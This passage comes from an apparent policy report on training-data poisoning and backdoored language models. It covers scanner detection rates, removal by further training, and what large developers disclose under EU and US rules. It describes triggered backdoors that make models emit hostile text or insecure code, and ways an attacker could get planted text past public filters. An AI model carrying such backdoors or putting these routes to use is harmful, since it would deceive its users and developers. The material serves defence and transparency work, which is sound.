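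The researchers tried the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat one hostile sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared. Text often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half of the time.

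Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 13. The scanner may also detect a smaller share of backdoors made by other people. Two earlier scanners did worse on these models than in their own papers.

The poisoned models in this test had all learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results may not apply as well to planted web content. A model may memorize a few hundred documents less strongly when they are mixed with billions of others in pretraining, and those documents would not normally have the conversation format that the scanner uses to draw out the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and that it needs the model's files. Customers of a closed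 model therefore could not scan it, though its developer could.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders can't find a good backdoor unless they know the attacker's goal. It also warns of false alarms, because models already have countless harmless habits that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Microsoft's scanner found most of the simple backdoors without being given the attacker's goal, which contradicts the strongest version of the argument. But the warning about false alarms is sound for behaviour that varies from one answer to the next, and a planted brand preference may have no trigger to find.

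A scanner can be useful even if it does not recover the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts close to the trigger in meaning. On a model whose trigger was a marker for deployment, its top group of prompts was about deployment, although none of them set off the backdoor. A person would still have to work out why that subject mattered.

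Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which simple detectors distinguished backdoored from normal behaviour almost perfectly, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of known triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some of the internal signals that revealed the trigger did not control the language switch, so turning off those signals would not necessarily prevent it.

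These detectors could catch a backdoor that a scan had missed, but only when someone used it. They would also need an extremely low false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 1,000 requests, a billion requests would produce a million false alarms.

### Removing planted behaviour by further training

A developer who suspects poisoning can train the model further on clean data without first finding the poison. How well this works depends heavily on what the model has learned. Clean post-training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, and Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training also failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments at Anthropic.

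Souly and colleagues measured how fast a backdoor fades when pretraining continues on clean text. They started with three copies of a model, trained on different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. All three almost always switched to German when the trigger appeared. After at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text, the backdoor had weakened in all three, but at different speeds. In one copy, the backdoor weakened faster at first than in another, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers could not explain the differences, so developers cannot use these results to determine how much clean training is enough to remove a backdoor.

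Specialised training may do better. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which a targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. It adds that neither this result nor the detection results are a general guarantee. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't test directly whether the backdoor is gone.

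The most reliable remedy is to train a new model without the poisoned documents, but this is expensive and requires finding them first. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. That would cost about $2.75 million at typical rental prices, and a frontier model would cost far more.

Because developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work whatever the trigger is, but they slow down ordinary work, since many legitimate programs are installed by downloading and running code. They do not help when the planted behaviour is a false answer about honey, because there is no command to block.

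## What developers disclose about their data controls

Researchers know how the Olmo 3 and FineWeb filters work because the developers published their methods and data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not publish these for their leading models. To learn how these companies guard against planted content, outsiders rely mainly on two kinds of document. One is the system card or model card that a developer releases with a new model, mostly to report tests of its abilities and behaviour. The other is the public summary of training content that EU law requires, described earlier.

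System cards contain little about training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages but describes the training data in less than one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful change in the training summary. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) does not describe the data and instead refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

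### What four large developers state

The EU summaries contain more detail because every developer fills in the same form. The table compares four of them. Anthropic's column also includes information from the training-data section of the Claude Fable 5.1 system card.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Claude Opus 5, 23 July 2026; Claude Fable 5.1 card, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro family, 2 July 2026 | Muse Spark, 8 July 2026 |
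| Public sources named | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Common Crawl | None | Public Facebook and Instagram posts |
| Crawler | ClaudeBot | GPTBot | Link to a list | Link to a web page |
| Policy on robots.txt | Follows it "where appropriate" | Designed to follow it | Common crawlers follow it | "Standard web protocols" |
| Filtering | Classification; filtering, scoring and blocking of illegal content | Quality, safety, personal information, piracy sites | Quality and safety | Cleaning, filtering, summarisation and ratings |
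| Deduplication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| User data | Chats and coding sessions, with permission or after feedback | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings | Gemini chats and other products | Facebook, Instagram and use of the model |
| Checks on vendors' work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Records of each document's origin | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
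| Poisoning or insider tampering | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The blank areas do not show that the companies lack these controls. Anthropic knows about the threat, since its researchers took part in the 250-document study. The form has no question about poisoning, but developers could describe a defence in the optional box at the end for other information about data processing. OpenAI and Meta wrote "N/A" in that box, Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" and Google left it empty.

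A few phrases in the documents could refer to defences against poisoning. Anthropic writes in the system card that it conducts due diligence on its training data, but this could equally mean checks for copyright or privacy problems. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes quality filtering as a way to reduce risks and make the data more reliable, without naming the risks. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal material may include hash-matching, which presumably means comparing files with known illegal material. That would not show whether someone had swapped an image after a dataset's maker listed it.

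Anthropic also has standards for pay and working conditions on the platforms that supply its contract workers, but these standards do not show whether anyone checks the work for sabotage.

The forms give more detail about how outsiders' content could enter the data. OpenAI and Anthropic both list document-sharing sites among the main kinds of site they crawl, and many of these sites let anyone upload a file. Meta trains on public posts from its own social networks, where an outsider needs only an account to post. Meta can see an account's age and behaviour, which could help it spot organised posting, but it does not say whether it uses this information to select training data.

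Meta also reports that "external vendor networks" help curate and enrich its data. Meta explains on its training data page that labels may describe a text's topic or safety, or record human ratings. If ratings help decide what stays in the training set, a dishonest contractor could let planted text through without writing any of it. Meta does not explain in the summary how much influence a single rating has.

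Several dates in the forms are hard to interpret. OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before the company existed, so some of that material probably came from someone else's crawl. Google gives its latest date of data collection as January 2025, which is Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff. A knowledge cutoff is the point after which a model has little information about events, but a developer may still collect fine-tuning data later. Anyone checking whether a page planted in March 2025 could have reached Gemini 3 Pro needs the latest collection date.

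One form can also cover many models. Google lists eight models in the Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and describes their data together. If an outsider poisoned the fine-tuning data for one of these models, a reader could not tell from the form which models used that data.

OpenAI applies its form to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This probably includes GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI does not define the lifecycle. Google's form predates Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October. Meta's form covers Muse Spark but not the newer Muse Wonder. The table's wording is the best guide to current practice at Google and Meta, but their newest models may differ.

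Safety reports about finished models do not fill these gaps. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, but a model could pass tests for all three and still contain an unnoticed backdoor. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. For example, a backdoor with a secret trigger could cause failures that those tests do not reveal.

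### How the EU summary works in practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish the summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the European market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). The requirement also covers open models. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that a company that significantly modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification. A developer who keeps training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

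The rule about modified models makes poisoned data harder to trace. If a company fine-tunes an open model that already contains a backdoor, the company's summary would describe its own data. A reader would have to find the original developer's summary to learn anything about the data that caused the backdoor.

Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that more than six months after the Commission released the form for the required summary, no major developer had published one. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among them. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

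This changed around 2 August 2026, when the EU gained the power to enforce the rule. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that the lab thought should have one but whose summaries it could not find. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were among the 46. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder were on neither list.

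The lab cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is investigating compliance. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is enough to matter to the largest developers, but completing the form carefully will not lead a company to describe a control that the form doesn't cover.

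In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it also listed summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, so a defender can download DeepSeek-V4 and scan it for backdoors, but researchers can't use the parameters to search the training data for planted pages. DeepSeek's public summary received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

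Grades for other developers were mostly a little better.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades measure how well a summary informs the public, especially people whose work a developer may have used. A high grade does not show that a developer's data is protected against poisoning, because the developer could list every source accurately and still train on a false claim that someone planted in one of them.

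This follows from the form's purpose, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as increasing transparency and helping people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. A novelist mainly needs to know whether a developer took text from a particular site, but a defender also needs to know when the developer took it and what happened to it afterwards.

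Developers could disclose some of this on the form by answering more precisely. According to PYMNTS, they are supposed to list the top 10% of domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of data collected. For a crawl as large as Common Crawl's August 2026 release, that would be about 3.3 million domains. In August the lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl had not said which releases they used.

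The release dates would help investigators trace planted content. Suppose a company planted false claims about honey on 300 websites in May and deleted them in July. Common Crawl's archives are public, so an investigator who discovered this could check which releases had captured the pages. If a developer had named the releases it used, the investigator could then rule its model out or identify it as worth testing. A list of domains would be weaker evidence, because a domain can hold both good pages and planted ones, and a list of 10% of domains would leave out many small sites.

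The sizes that developers report are also too vague for anyone to calculate a poison rate, since "more than 10 trillion tokens" could mean 11 trillion or 50 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the form's coverage of every stage from pretraining to post-training, but criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures. In *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

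### Duties that could reveal a control

Other EU rules bear more directly on poisoning, but the public sees less of what developers report under them. The AI Act also requires developers to prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover where the data came from, how developers cleaned and selected it, and how they look for unsuitable sources. A source full of planted claims is unsuitable, so an honest and complete account would probably mention any control against poisoning.

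The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their summaries that they have signed it, while Meta states that it has not. For the most capable models, the code's safety chapter lists checking training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insider threats. Signing the code is the most direct public commitment OpenAI or Anthropic has made on the subject, but outsiders cannot tell from it what the companies check or how often.

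A check for tampering would also miss most of the routes described so far. It can show that someone inside a company altered a file after collection. But a false comment about honey was already on the page when the crawler copied it, so the stored copy would match the original.

The AI Act mentions data poisoning in its cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules apply to the finished system and its provider and do not require developers of general-purpose models to publish their data controls.

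California's transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. Among other things, the summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, the use of model-written data, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the datasets and for what purpose. A company that removes suspected poison could therefore have to disclose the removal, but "filtering for quality and safety" might well be enough, since the law requires only a high-level summary.

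A newer California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The law's cybersecurity provisions concern the theft or alteration of unreleased model parameters, not the collection of training data. Anthropic says in the Claude Fable 5.1 card that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers this law and the EU code.

### Official security guidance

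Government advice on data controls is more specific than the law. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security*, which covers expired-domain attacks and edits timed to be included in a snapshot. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and asking the suppliers of datasets and models for assurances about their data.

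The US standards agency NIST classifies poisoning attacks and possible defences in a March 2025 report on attacks against machine learning. It also recommends that makers of web datasets publish hashes and that downloaders check them.

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, goes further by asking developers who use public data to record at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time they obtained it. The code assumes that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. With such a record, a developer who learned about the honey campaign could search for the affected pages and leave them out of the next training run.

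All three documents are voluntary, and none requires a company to disclose that it follows the advice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not mention any of them in their EU summaries. The table shows how much the public could learn about a control against poisoning from each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Who can read it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | Mainly sources; a control only if the developer volunteers it |
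| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request | How the developer looks for unsuitable sources |
| EU code of practice | The commitments are public; developers report the details to the AI Office | A promise to check for tampering |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | Sources, and possibly the purpose of cleaning |
| US and British security guidance | Everyone | Recommended controls, but not who uses them |
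| Fully open data and code | Everyone | Which checks the developer ran and what they removed |

### What openness adds

The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* report shows how much more a developer can disclose. It lists the crawl archives and filters used and the number of documents left after each major step. It does not describe a control designed specifically against poisoning, but researchers can examine the released data and code to see whether one exists. They can infer very little from the same omission in a report on a closed model, because they cannot check its data and code.

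Open data has already helped auditors find planted material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* located a crawler trap's page in FineWeb, and Li and colleagues counted state media articles in the same corpus. Graf and colleagues could estimate how likely a comment is to reach a training set because they could run their test pages through the Olmo 3 filters. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat these studies on the data for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

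An attacker can use the same information to test planted text against the filters in private, post only what passes, and concentrate on a developer's favourite sources. Knowing the filters may not help much with comments, since Graf and colleagues gained little by revising theirs to suit them. An attacker who writes entire pages would have more control over the result.

If a developer publishes its list of sources after it has finished collecting data, auditors can use the list to search that collection, but nobody can use it to add to the collection. The list may still help an attacker predict the next collection, especially if the developer uses the same sources every year. Varying the collection dates as well would make the next collection harder to target while keeping most of the benefit to auditors.

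Smaller developers can download open datasets such as FineWeb or the Olmo 3 data instead of running their own crawl, so one planted page may enter many models. But because the data is public, a researcher who finds the page can tell everyone which document to remove. Developers who have already trained on the page would still have to decide whether to retrain.

### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold details. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models to find a good mixture of data, and a rival could avoid that expense by copying the mixture. In December 2025 xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a serious argument against publishing exact proportions or the terms of data purchases, but a much weaker one against disclosing that a company records page addresses or checks hashes,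 because official guidance already recommends both practices.

Cost is a weaker excuse for the largest companies. Tech Policy Press argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what smaller developers have done, and the high grades for Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative support this. The comparison is not entirely fair, because developers who use openly licensed text risk less by publishing their sources.

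Lawsuits give companies another reason to be vague, because a developer who lists every source may give a publisher the evidence it needs to sue. The AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, and notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. Scannell and colleagues note that the EU's requirements aim partly to help people enforce their rights, particularly copyright.

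This concern conflicts with the British guidance. A record of every page's address and collection date is one of the best tools for removing poisoned data after an attack, but a court could order a developer to hand the same record to a copyright owner. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore keep poorer records than its security team would like. Regulators could reduce the conflict by letting developers show the records to a security auditor in confidence, though a court could still demand them.

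Security is the strongest reason for withholding some details, but it applies more to some controls than to others. Knowing a quality filter's exact threshold helps an attacker write text that passes it. OpenAI's vendors have a similar reason not to tell contractors which signs of machine-written work their reviewers noticed. Knowing about a hash check, however, does not help anyone make a different file with the same hash. Randomly ordering Wikipedia's articles would also keep working after Wikimedia announced it, as long as nobody could predict the order.

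Developers could disclose that a control exists, which routes into the training data it covers and how well it performs, without publishing the settings an attacker would need. One useful figure would be the share of harmless test documents that get through the whole pipeline into the training set. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not give this figure in their public summaries.
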